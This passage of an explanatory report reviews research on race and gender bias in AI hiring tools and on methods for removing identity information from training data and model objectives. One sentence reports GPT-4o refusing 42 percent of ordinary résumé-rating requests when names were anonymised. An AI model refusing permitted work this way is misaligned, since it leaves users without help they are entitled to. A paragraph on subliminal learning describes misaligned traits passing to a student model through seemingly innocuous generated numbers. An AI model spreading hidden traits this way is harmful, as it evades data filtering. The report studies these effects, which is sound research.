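All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than White men. The pattern held in both male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. Because scores cluster, even a difference of a third of a point out of 100 can move many people across a cutoff, though how many depends on where the employer sets it.

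Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models favored non-White candidates and slightly favored women. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested embedding models, which turn each text into a vector so that a system can find the résumés closest to a job description. These models favored White-associated names and disadvantaged Black men, according to *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*.

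### Why audits disagree about who is favored

The audits disagree partly because models differ. Gao and colleagues' test of matched pairs found an advantage for White names in one model, for Black names in another and for neither in a third. The type of model may matter too. Developers usually train embedding models to match related texts, and chat models to give answers that people approve of. If training for approval makes chat models favor women and minorities, embedding models might not favor them. But the two types also do different tasks, so comparing them can't show whether the training is responsible.

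Audits of the same model can disagree. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive gender and racial bias. The other found neither, but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. The auditors' choices of jobs, prompts and names must therefore account for some of the difference. Adding realistic details to a hiring prompt can also bring out bias that doesn't appear with a bare prompt.

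The choice of groups to compare can hide an effect. In An and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Black women scored 0.156 points higher than White women, while Black men scored 0.303 points lower than White men. If an auditor combined the sexes in equal numbers, the two differences would mostly cancel, and Black applicants would score only about 0.07 points lower than White applicants. An auditor who used only women's names would conclude that the model favored Black applicants.

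The order of the résumés can also distort an audit. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* cites an experiment in which ChatGPT favored whichever résumé it processed first. An auditor who always put the White candidate first would mistake this for racial bias, so a sound test has to present each pair in both orders.

Auditors also measure the size of bias in different ways. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names and reported effects ranging from about 0.2 to more than 2 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Statisticians usually call 0.8 large. But some models give almost the same score every time, so even a modest difference produces a huge d. A half-point penalty gives a d of 2 if scores typically vary by a quarter of a point, but only 0.1 if they vary by five points.

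### A hiring tool that passed in aggregate

Two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions about the hiring vendor pymetrics because one pooled all the jobs and the other analyzed each job separately. The company's own researchers had found no racial differences large enough to raise concern under US guidelines. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, then obtained the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

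The tool has applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. A separate algorithm for each client then compares their play with that of at least 50 current employees. Although the tool isn't a language model, the study is relevant to blind training because the games contain no names, dialect or other obvious signs of identity.

Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. But among positions with at least 30 applicants who reported their race, 10.6 percent had a ratio for Black applicants that was below 0.8 and statistically significant after a correction for the number of positions tested. These positions received about 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants,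 the corresponding figures were 5.3 and 15 percent.

Pooling results across jobs hides such gaps because it averages good results with bad ones, while employers hire for one position at a time. Suppose equal numbers of Black and White people apply for a finance job and a warehouse job. The tool recommends 60 percent of White applicants for each job, but only 42 percent of Black applicants for the finance job and 60 percent for the warehouse job. The ratio of Black to White recommendation rates is 0.70 for the finance job, which clearly fails, but the pooled ratio is 0.85, which passes. In more extreme cases, a group can do better than others in some jobs and worse in others. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said this was roughly what they found (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

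New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, although many positions have too few applicants in some groups for a reliable estimate. This problem was worse in the pymetrics data because only about 40 percent of applicants reported their race.

The company had also tried to prevent these gaps. Outside researchers whom it funded inspected seven of its models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Large gaps appeared despite this safeguard and the lack of obvious identity cues in the inputs. Because the company used the safeguard, the results don't show what strictly blind training would have produced. One possible reason for the gaps is that the people who apply for a particular job differ from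 those on whom the company checked the model. The study did not test whether the games predict performance at work, so its results can't show how much of a gap reflects real differences between applicants.

### What a name swap leaves out

Names are a poor proxy for race. Many Black Americans have names that don't signal their race, and a distinctively Black name may also suggest a social class or a generation. Wilson and Caliskan found that how often names appear in text affected which résumés the models selected, so what looks like a racial penalty could partly be a penalty for rare names.

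Real applicants also differ in more than their names. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that employers infer gender from wording, and that women who use less feminine language in cover letters are less likely to get jobs in male-dominated fields. A name-swap test keeps the wording constant, so it can't detect any effect of wording. Hofmann and colleagues used unpaired tweets for a similar reason, warning that a test may underestimate the harm to speakers if it removes every other difference between them.

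The alternative is to study real people. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) used résumés from real candidates who had declared their race or gender, and compared how often models gave each group a good score. These résumés contain all the usual proxies for race and gender, but they also reflect any real differences in qualifications.

### Why audits cannot identify the training step at fault

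Neither kind of audit reveals which part of training produced a bias. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the tilt toward women and non-White candidates comes from post-training meant to correct earlier biases. An and colleagues suggest two causes, views common in internet text and debiasing that went too far in some directions. Both explanations fit the similarity between models from different companies, because the companies train on much of the same text and use similar post-training methods.

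Removing identity cues from pretraining text might help if the bias comes from that text, but it would leave the cause in place if the bias comes from human raters or a deliberate correction. An auditor can narrow the possibilities by comparing the base model with the finished one, where a developer has released both. A bias that appears only in the finished model could come from any of several post-training stages. To find out which, someone has to train the same model twice and change only one step.

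## Experiments that strip identity from the training data

Scrubbing, the most literal form of identity-blind training, deletes names, pronouns and identity words from the text before the model is trained on it. In experiments, it has usually narrowed the gap between groups without closing it, and on one task it had almost no effect.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

The best-known test uses the same online biographies as Chen and colleagues. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 of them from a public archive of web pages. They removed the first sentence of each, which states the person's occupation, and trained models to predict the occupation from the rest. They then trained the models again after deleting the person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "Mr."

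Before scrubbing, the simplest model correctly classified 71 percent of the male surgeons and 54.5 percent of the female ones. Women were 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6 percent of those the model classified correctly, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a profession more male than it is. In most other occupations, the model also reduced the share of whichever sex was in the minority.

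Scrubbing narrowed the gaps and barely changed accuracy, but some gaps were still large. The gaps also still tended to hurt whichever sex was the minority in an occupation. Across occupations, the correlation between the gap and the share of women was 0.82 to 0.86 before scrubbing, depending on the model, and still 0.71 to 0.74 afterward.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also tried to predict gender from the scrubbed text, using equal numbers of men and women from each occupation. Their best model was right 68.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It relied heavily on words like "women", "husband" and "mother". A developer could delete those too, but too many other words correlate with gender to delete them all.

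Such a weak signal would preserve only a small part of a prejudice in the labels, according to the formula for the gap that remains after deletion. But the labels here are people's stated occupations, not a manager's opinions, so the remaining gaps probably have another cause. Men and women in the same occupation may specialize in different things or describe their work differently.

Scrubbing the training data also left the neural model poorly prepared for unscrubbed text. When the researchers tested it on biographies containing "she", it gave the word more weight than a model trained with pronouns did. The word had been removed from its training biographies, but the model started from word vectors learned on other text, and those vectors already contained information about gender. A developer who scrubs the training data should therefore also scrub the text the model receives in use.

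### Why scrubbing can fail on a pretrained model

Pretraining makes this problem worse, because the model has already been trained on a great deal of unscrubbed text. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Such classifiers often flag harmless comments that mention gay people or certain other groups. The researchers tried to prevent this by deleting identity terms from the fine-tuning comments.

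This worked only when Steed and colleagues skipped pretraining and started from random weights. Different terms then attracted the most false alarms, and the correlation between the old and new patterns was 0.09, compared with 0.93 with pretraining. The pretrained model classified a comment consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic, which they suspect it had learned from pejorative uses on the web. Skipping pretraining isn't a realistic solution, since it reduced the classifier's accuracy from 94.3 to 67.4 percent.

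Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, proposed a more specific explanation. Models of this type learn by predicting hidden words from the words around them. The hidden word is sometimes an identity term and sometimes a word that often appears near it, so the model learns to associate the two. If a developer later deletes the identity term, the associated words can act as proxies for it.

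To test this, Panda and colleagues looked for words that appear unusually often with identity terms. For an identity term a and another word w, they calculated

score = log[P(a and w) / (P(a) × P(w))] / -log P(a and w)

The score is 1 if the two words always appear together, 0 if they are independent, and it approaches -1 if they never appear together. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT, another early language model, after hiding the identity terms and every word whose score exceeded a cutoff. In the table, the occupation gap is the typical difference between the shares of men and women whose occupation the model recognized. The last column is an average over identity terms in artificial test sentences.

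| Words hidden in fine-tuning | Occupation gap | Occupation accuracy | Harmless sentences flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.145 | 86.0% | 7.3% |
| A random 30 percent | 0.110 | 85.4% | 7.7% |
| Identity terms | 0.103 | 85.9% | 7.7% |
| Identity terms and their proxies | 0.088 | 84.4% | 1.8% |

Hiding identity terms alone did not improve the toxicity classifier, but it cut the occupation gap by 29 percent. Hiding random words reduced the gap almost as much, so part of that improvement may have little to do with gender. Hiding proxies as well as identity terms cut the occupation gap by 39 percent but somewhat reduced accuracy. It also cut false alarms about toxicity by three-quarters. On real comments, the false-alarm rate fell by about half, from 3.6 to 1.7 percent.

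These results fit the proxy explanation but don't prove it. The words most associated with "gay" included slurs and insults, and hiding them also changes what the model learns about toxicity in general. Like other word-list deletions, the method is label-free rather than strictly blind.

### How much of a résumé would have to go

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured how much must be deleted from real résumés to hide the applicant's gender. They used 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms, and matched men with women who had similar experience, education and skills. They scored each gender classifier by the probability that, given one résumé from a man and one from a woman, it would correctly identify the man's, so guessing would score 0.5.

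A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.85 on the full text. Removing names and contact details lowered the score to 0.78, and removing words like "waitress" lowered it to 0.75. Removing hobbies as well made no difference. But a more capable language model still scored 0.82 on the same stripped text.

Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted the words that model relied on most. They had to remove 10,000 words to lower the gender score to 0.72, and 40,000 to lower it to 0.54. A second model, which predicted who would be called back, lost accuracy only once the gender score fell to about 0.7. So a developer could remove a fair amount of gender information without making the callback predictions less accurate, but far from all of it.

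Even this may be too optimistic, because the researchers didn't retrain the gender classifier after each deletion. A classifier trained on the shortened résumés might have found other clues. But the loss of accuracy in predicting callbacks may be partly harmless, since the recruiters who made them may have been biased.

### Anonymized résumés and recent models

Most tests on newer models remove identity from the résumés given to a trained model, not from its training data. They can show whether proxies for identity still affect decisions, but not how a model trained on text without identity information would behave.

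Anonymizing looks very effective when résumés contain no proxies for gender, because removing the name makes the male and female versions identical. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, each with male and female names. Female names raised the overall rating by 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore name and gender made no significant difference. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the advantage, and any gap that remained could only be due to chance. However, GPT-4o refused 42 percent of requests when a placeholder replaced the name.

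In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one proxy for race to anonymized résumés, a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White and in the same cities. When the prompt also described a real employer, models recommended interviews more often for the candidates linked to the Black colleges. Tan and colleagues found the opposite for minority groups in Singapore, but both studies still found bias after names were removed.

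Reading a model's explanations would not have revealed the problem. In related tests where names signaled race and gender, Karvonen and Marks found no mention of either trait in the written reasoning of commercial models whose decisions were biased.

The wording of a description can matter as much as the name. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, stereotypically male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gender gap, so deleting them would have left the rest. However, the researchers chose the descriptions to match stereotypes, and real résumés may differ less between men and women.

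### Filters that mention no group

Developers also delete training text for reasons unrelated to fairness, and this too can affect groups unequally. C4, a large collection of web text, excludes every page that contained a word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that this filter removed about 42 percent of the documents in African American English, compared with about 6 percent of those in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. The filter matched words from a list that included "sex" and several slurs, so it treated health pages and friendly conversations containing those words the same way as abuse.

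Replacing the list with a trained classifier doesn't necessarily help. Panda and colleagues report that "gay" appears in 0.5 percent of the Wikipedia comments but in 3 percent of the toxic ones, so a classifier can lower its error rate by treating the word as evidence of toxicity. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues found that methods for making language models less toxic also made them worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups. They attributed this to similar accidental correlations in the toxicity datasets.

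More recent pretraining datasets often use classifiers to score page quality. In *AboutMe*, Lucy and colleagues (2024) tested ten quality and language filters on websites whose creators had described themselves. Some of the quality filters in effect selected pages by topic, and some language filters missed English from certain parts of the world. A filter that uses no group information can therefore still leave a model with less text by or about some groups. If it mostly removes harmless mentions of a group, the remaining text about that group could become more hostile overall.

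### Swapping identity terms instead of deleting them

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of the training texts with the identity terms swapped, which breaks the connection between those terms and the outcome. The method is group-aware because it swaps the terms deliberately. Pronouns are easy to swap and names are harder, while many proxies, such as a women's college or a neighborhood, have no obvious counterpart.

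In the earlier example of prejudiced managers, suppose the developer augments the data by copying every employee's record and reversing the group membership in the copy. Every rating now occurs equally often with both groups, so a regression gives group membership a weight of zero. But the copies keep the same club memberships and biased ratings, so belonging to the club still gets a weight of -0.3, the same as if the developer had deleted group membership. The model passes the name-swap test, but the gap between the groups is still 0.18.

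Chen and colleagues' experiment with biographies fits this account, since augmentation improved results on the swap test but did little to reduce the group gap. Steed and colleagues tried another group-aware method, discarding biographies to even out the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, but the pattern of gaps across occupations hardly changed.

Unlike scrubbing, augmentation keeps identity terms in the training data, so the model can learn to ignore them and should handle text that contains them better. A developer can also augment the pretraining text, but later fine-tuning on ordinary data may bring the bias back. Steed and colleagues found that bias in the fine-tuning data explained much more of a classifier's behavior than bias in the pretrained model did.

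### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers also train models on text written by other models, which can contain unintended traces of identity. In the German résumés that Leininger and colleagues studied, the most revealing neutral word was "Fachkraft" ("specialist"), which the models used more often under female names. Word choices like this let a classifier identify the gender in 83 percent of ChatGPT's résumés and 88 percent of Gemini's. A developer could remove the "Fachkraft" clue by replacing it and its synonyms with a single word, but would first have to notice the pattern.

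Subliminal learning is a more extreme case, because the data contain no clue that a person could recognize. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before fine-tuning. In another experiment, the model that wrote the numbers had been trained to behave badly. The copy trained on those numbers sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

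The effect depends on the two models having nearly the same starting weights, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers used models from different families. They also proved a simplified version of the result. If a teacher and a student start with identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step, then a small step by the student toward the teacher's outputs cannot move it away from the teacher's weights, whatever the outputs are about. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore changes the student's weights in roughly the way the teacher's had changed, even if the numbers contain no hidden message about owls.

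Cloud and colleagues studied animal preferences and harmful behavior, not demographic bias. If a bias against a group can spread in the same way, deleting every name and identity term from a biased model's output would not stop the bias from passing to a model that started from the same weights and was trained on that output. To prevent this, the developer would need to generate the text with a model from a different family. Scrubbing text written by people does not raise this problem, because a human author shares no weights with the model.

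## Experiments that change the training objective without group labels

A developer can change how the model learns from each example without deleting words from the training text. Methods that do this target shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. A neural network tends to learn an easy shortcut before it learns the task. Examples that are unusually easy for the model, or that it keeps getting wrong, can therefore point to a shortcut even if nobody knows whether it involves sex, race or something else.

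Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested this idea on pictures of handwritten digits, colored so that each digit almost always had its own color. A network trained to recognize the digits scored only 50 percent on test pictures where color and digit were unrelated, compared with 96 percent for a network trained without the correlation. When they trained a network to recognize the color instead, the same correlation did no harm. Both networks trained with the correlation relied mainly on color because it is easier to learn than shape. The digit network also learned the pictures that fit the pattern early in training and the exceptions later.

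Similarly, an occupation classifier that learns early that biographies of women are often about nurses might quickly get female nurses right but keep misclassifying female surgeons. The developer can give the nurses less weight in training or the surgeons more.

### How BLIND weights its examples

BLIND, the method by Orgad and Belinkov, mainly reduces the weight of easy examples. The main model turns a text into a vector and uses the vector to predict the answer. A small second model, the success detector, receives only this vector and estimates the probability that the main model's answer is right. The loss for each example is

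loss = (1 - p)^γ × ordinary loss

where p is the probability that the detector gave to what actually happened, whether success or failure, and γ sets the strength of the method. Both models keep learning throughout, but the detector's own errors don't change the main model's vectors.

Suppose γ is 2 and the main model gets two examples right. If the detector gave the first example a 0.9 chance of success, that example's weight is 0.1², or 0.01. If it gave the second a 0.5 chance, the weight is 0.5², or 0.25, so the second example counts 25 times as much. If the detector gives an example a 0.9 chance of success but the main model gets it wrong, p is 0.1 and the weight is 0.9², or 0.81.

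The detector is worse at distinguishing the main model's successes from its failures than this description suggests. It was right 85 percent of the time on biographies and 76 percent on tweets, but always predicting success would have worked almost as well, because the main models trained with BLIND had test accuracies of 83 and 76 percent. The detector correctly predicted about 95 percent of the main model's successes but only 22 to 33 percent of its failures. BLIND therefore mostly reduces the weight of examples the main model already gets right.

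Orgad and Belinkov tested the method on the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected and on 100,000 tweets, using BERT and a similar model called DeBERTa. For the tweets, the model had to predict whether the writer had used a happy or a sad emoji. The researchers built the dataset so that 70 percent of the happy tweets were in African American English and 70 percent of the sad ones were in mainstream English, which meant the model could use dialect as a shortcut. For each possible answer, they calculated the difference between groups in the share of cases that the model classified correctly, and then took the typical difference across answers.

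With BERT, BLIND reduced the gap on tweets from 26.7 to 24.0 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 77.9 to 76.1 percent. The researchers also tried a version with group labels, in which the detector predicted the dialect instead of whether the main model would succeed. That version cut the gap to 12.4 points with the same accuracy as BLIND, so most of its improvement depended on knowing the groups.

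On biographies, BLIND reduced accuracy from 86.4 to 82.6 percent and left the gap between men and women at about 13.7 points. But it lowered the correlation between the gap and the share of women in an occupation from 0.81 to 0.69. Scrubbing names and gendered words produced almost the same correlation and reduced the gap to 12.3 points, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Even the modest gain on tweets may have little to do with detecting shortcuts. As a control, Orgad and Belinkov trained the detector on random labels. In their full results, the gap for this control is 25.3 points with BERT and 24.3 with DeBERTa, the same as for BLIND. (Their summary table gives different figures for the control, including an implausible 48 points for BERT.) They report that BLIND differed significantly from ordinary training and the control did not, but this doesn't establish that BLIND differed from the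 control.

### Giving more weight to mistakes

*Learning from Failure* is also the name of Nam and colleagues' training method, which uses two networks. The first has a loss that favors examples it already gets right with confidence, so it exaggerates whatever shortcut it learned early on. The second learns from the same examples with the weight

weight = first network's loss / (first network's loss + second network's loss)

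If the first network's loss on an example is 2 and the second's is 0.5, the weight is 0.8. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.4, the weight is 0.2. The second network's training therefore gives more weight to examples where the shortcut fails.

Nam and colleagues tried this on photographs of celebrities, where hair color correlates with gender. On photographs that went against that correlation, accuracy at recognizing hair color rose from 52.5 to 81.2 percent, close to the 83.4 percent of a method that used gender labels. For heavy makeup, a harder target, accuracy rose only from 33.8 to 45.5 percent. The method requires a first network that has learned the shortcut and little else. On the colored digits, it did not help when the first network was trained with an ordinary loss.

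*Just Train Twice* gives more weight to mistakes in a simpler way. It trains one model briefly, then trains a second on data that repeats each example the first got wrong several times. The list of mistakes stays fixed, whereas robust optimization keeps recalculating which examples have the highest loss. In an experiment on photographs of birds, updating the list too often reduced accuracy for the worst-served group.

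The paper's most relevant test for language models is detecting toxic online comments. The paper groups comments by which identity they mention and whether they are toxic, then reports accuracy for the group where the classifier does worst. Training twice raised this worst-group accuracy from 57.4 to 69.3 percent, while average accuracy fell from 92.6 to 91.1 percent. Worst-group accuracy was 58.8 percent with Learning from Failure and 69.9 percent with a method that used group labels.

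The list of mistakes included 97 percent of the training examples from the group that ordinary training did worst on, but these made up only 8 percent of the list, so most of the extra weight went to other comments. The paper also notes that balancing the numbers of toxic and harmless comments works about as well as the method that uses group labels. Much of the gain may therefore come from correcting the shortage of toxic examples, which doesn't require finding a bias about identity.

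Another approach trains a second network, called the adversary, to choose the weights. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020), the adversary receives the task labels and the features that are not protected attributes. It is trained to raise the main model's loss by giving more weight to examples where the model does badly, while the main model is trained to lower the loss. Because the weights depend on features and labels, similar examples should receive similar weights, so the adversary should pick out groups of similar people the model serves badly more readily than single odd records. Lahoti and colleagues report that the method improved the model's ranking of cases within the worst-served groups. They tested it on tables of personal data, not text.

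### Changing the vectors

If every nurse's biography produced nearly the same vector, the vector would reveal little about whether the nurse was a man or a woman. Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2024), in *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization*, add a penalty based on this idea:

total loss = task loss + λ × distance of each vector from its class center + loss for classifying the centers

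A class center is a running average of the vectors for examples with the same label, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term keeps the centers of different classes distinguishable.

The researchers then trained a classifier to predict gender from BERT's vectors for biographies. Its accuracy, averaged over the two genders, fell from 67.0 to 59.2 percent, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy at predicting occupation barely changed. For tweets labeled by the writer's inferred race, the averaged accuracy at predicting race fell from 93.3 to 66.7 percent. Both results were better than those of the comparison methods that used group labels.

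However, Masoudian and colleagues measured how well the vectors revealed identity, not whether the model worked equally well for each group. Pulling vectors toward class centers doesn't ensure that each person's vector moves toward the correct center. If the model misclassifies a female surgeon as a nurse, training may move her vector closer to a typical nurse's. The researchers also removed explicit identity words from the text first, so their experiments used no group labels but were not strictly identity-blind.

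*MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) uses BLIND's success detector with a different remedy. It attaches a detector to every layer, on the theory that early layers hold simple word associations and later ones hold subtler stereotypes. An example counts as suspicious if a detector's score is above a threshold or the main model gets it wrong. At each layer, another small model learns to tell suspicious examples from the rest, while the main model learns to produce vectors that prevent it from doing so.

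Using all the layers appears to matter. For BERT on biographies, the gap was 13.5 points after ordinary training, 12.8 when the method was used without detection across layers, and 10.1 with the full method. The full method lowered accuracy from 86.9 to 85.7 percent.

### Using names and descriptions of groups

The name penalty in *What's in a Name?* is more targeted because it specifies which kind of information the model should ignore. Suppose the model gives actual surgeons a lower probability of being surgeons when their names have vectors close to those of typical women's names. The penalty grows with this correlation, so training weakens the correlation. Only the penalty uses the names, so the finished model doesn't need them. The paper reports that two versions of the method reduced both race and gender bias in occupation predictions, with almost no loss in the overall true-positive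 rate. The method can't correct a bias against people whose names reveal nothing about their group.

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2024), in *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information*, describe the groups in words instead. Their method, DAFair, uses pairs of short texts, such as one introducing a man's biography and a matching one for a woman's. During training, it compares the vector for each real biography with the vectors for both texts and converts the two similarities into shares that add up to 1. The penalty is zero when the shares are equal and grows as they move apart:

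total loss = task loss + λ × difference between the shares and an even split

ChatGPT wrote ten such pairs for each task, and training used four at a time. DAFair doesn't need group labels on individual biographies, but it isn't strictly blind because someone has to name the groups. It also can't address a group that the pairs don't describe.

### Results on the same two tasks

Three teams tested overlapping sets of these methods on the biographies and tweets. The table shows the group gap with BERT in percentage points, where smaller is better.

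| Method | Biographies, Orgad and Belinkov | Biographies, Yin and colleagues | Biographies, Iskander and colleagues | Tweets, Orgad and Belinkov | Tweets, Yin and colleagues | Tweets, Iskander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 26.7 | 24.3 | 25.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 13.6 | 13.2 | 14.2 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 23.7 |
| BLIND | 13.7 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 24.0 | 20.2 | 22.7 |
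| MABR | – | 10.1 | – | – | 13.7 | – |
| DAFair | – | – | 12.3 | – | – | 21.7 |

BLIND and Just Train Twice reduced bias more on the tweets, where the researchers had planted a correlation between dialect and emoji, than on the biographies, where the gap arose naturally. The theory would predict this, because the planted correlation is useless for the real task, while the gaps in the biographies may partly reflect differences in what men and women write about their work.

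MABR has the best results, reducing the gap by about a quarter on biographies and by 44 percent on tweets. But the team that invented MABR also ran the comparison, and DAFair was likewise tested by its own inventors. A test by an outside team would be more convincing, particularly since the results for Just Train Twice on tweets varied so much between experiments.

### How group labels enter through tuning

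All these methods have settings, such as γ or the number of times to repeat each mistake, and a developer who chooses them by results for each group needs group labels.

*Just Train Twice* shows how much results can depend on using group labels to choose a method's settings. In the photographs of celebrities, where the worst-served group was blond men, the method classified 81.1 percent of that group correctly when the researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy, but only 40.6 percent when they chose them by average accuracy. For Learning from Failure, the figures were 77.2 and 24.4 percent. When tuned without group labels, both methods did worse than ordinary training tuned for the worst group, which reached 47.2 percent. Tuning for average accuracy tended to select longer training and weaker limits on the model, which allowed it to fit the shortcut.

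Tuning does not need many group labels. On the bird photographs, Just Train Twice kept its full benefit when tuned with 119 labeled examples, but not with half that many. A developer who can legally and practically collect a few hundred group labels therefore has a much easier problem than one who can collect none.

Orgad and Belinkov tried to avoid the need for group labels by using the rule described earlier, which picks the strongest setting that keeps accuracy above 95 percent of the best achieved. They chose this rule after examining how group gaps changed across many settings. Applying it to new data requires no group labels, but it does require assuming that stronger settings reduce bias there too. Iskander and colleagues used a threshold of 97 percent and Yin and colleagues used 98, and a developer without group labels can't tell which threshold is best.

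Yin and colleagues are also unclear about their own tuning. They say they chose the number of training rounds with a criterion that balances accuracy against fairness, which would require group labels, but they also say they selected models without those labels. If the first statement is accurate, their version of MABR was not strictly blind.

Iskander and colleagues applied the 97 percent rule to every method in their main comparison. Under that rule, Just Train Twice reduced the gap on tweets by 1.7 points. It reduced the gap by 7.3 points in Orgad and Belinkov's experiment, where the researchers matched its accuracy to BLIND's and used group labels to break ties. The two experiments also differed in other details of training, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

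### When the bias is not a shortcut

BLIND is based on the assumption that simple clues in a complex language task are suspect. But "completed a nursing degree" is a simple and good clue to someone's occupation. A method that downweights easy examples will also downweight those from which the model learns such clues, which may be why BLIND lost accuracy on biographies.

A bias can also be harmful even when it is hard to learn. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, a correlation that was harder to learn than the task was harmless, where each picture of a digit contained everything needed to identify it. A résumé predicts hiring outcomes much less reliably, so a model can keep improving by picking up weak clues. In the earlier example of prejudiced managers, fifty weak proxies together carried nearly all of the prejudice, although none of them alone would have made a case look easy.

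Prejudiced labels are a worse problem, because they can make these methods increase bias. Suppose managers rate 100 skilled employees from group G and mark 20 of them "poor" out of prejudice, but mark all the skilled employees outside G "good". A first model that uses only skill will fairly predict "good" for all of these employees, but Just Train Twice counts the 20 predictions that contradict the "poor" labels as mistakes. If each of those 20 examples appears five times in the second round, skilled members of G have 100 "poor" labels and 80 "good" ones. A second model that can identify members of G from proxies will then make fewer errors by predicting "poor" for all the skilled members.

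BLIND would initially push in the same direction. Suppose the detector learns that the main model succeeds 80 percent of the time on skilled members of G. With γ at 2, each fair label then gets a weight of 0.04 and each prejudiced one gets 0.64, so the 20 prejudiced labels together count four times as much as the 80 fair ones. The weights would change as the model's predictions changed, but the method doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

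Ni, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, looked for biased labels in COMPAS, a dataset about whether US offenders reoffended. They trained a simple model without race and sorted its predictions by confidence. When confidence was below 60 percent, the accuracy and error rates for Black and white offenders differed by at most 13 percentage points. When it was above 80 percent, they differed by 35 to 37 points. Ni and colleagues conclude that the model had learned prejudice from the labels and that this prejudice shaped its high-confidence predictions. A real difference in reoffending rates could produce a similar pattern, so the result doesn't settle whether the labels are biased.

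Ni and colleagues' method starts one model on the uncertain cases and uses it to restrain a second model that starts on the confident ones. On COMPAS, it produced an average gap of 17.5 points in true-positive and false-positive rates, compared with 23.0 for Lahoti and colleagues' adversary, at nearly the same accuracy. They point out that the adversary has a different goal, improving accuracy for the worst-served group. They also measured both gaps against the recorded outcomes, so we can't tell from this comparison which predictions were closer to the truth.

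### From small classifiers to generative models

The text experiments used models such as BERT, a 2018 model with about 110 million parameters, to choose among fixed answers for short passages. Their results are most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a current model for a single decision with recorded outcomes, such as whom to interview, because it could use the same objectives almost unchanged. But a larger model may fit its training data so quickly that it makes few mistakes to learn from. *Just Train Twice* already has to stop the first round early for this reason.

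The effect of these methods in pretraining is much less clear. In next-word prediction, grammar and stock phrases are easy, while rare names, exact dates and typing errors are hard. Reducing the weight of easy predictions would therefore mostly affect ordinary language, and increasing the weight of mistakes would partly reward memorizing noise. In post-training, the "right" answer is often the one that human raters preferred. If the raters are prejudiced against a dialect, their preferences become prejudiced labels, and a method that gives more weight to examples where the model's output differs from those labels could strengthen the prejudice.

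The comparisons on biographies and tweets also measured gaps between groups, not whether changing only a name changes the output, so they don't show whether these methods would reduce the kind of bias that most résumé audits find in current models.

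## Experiments that erase identity from a model's internal representations

Deleting words from a text often fails because a model can infer a person's identity from the words that remain. Representation erasure instead removes the directions in the model's vectors that carry information about race, sex or another attribute, and leaves the text unchanged. In one set of hiring experiments, it nearly eliminated a gap of more than 11 percentage points between Black and White candidates. But researchers usually need information about groups to find the directions to remove.

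### How linear erasure works

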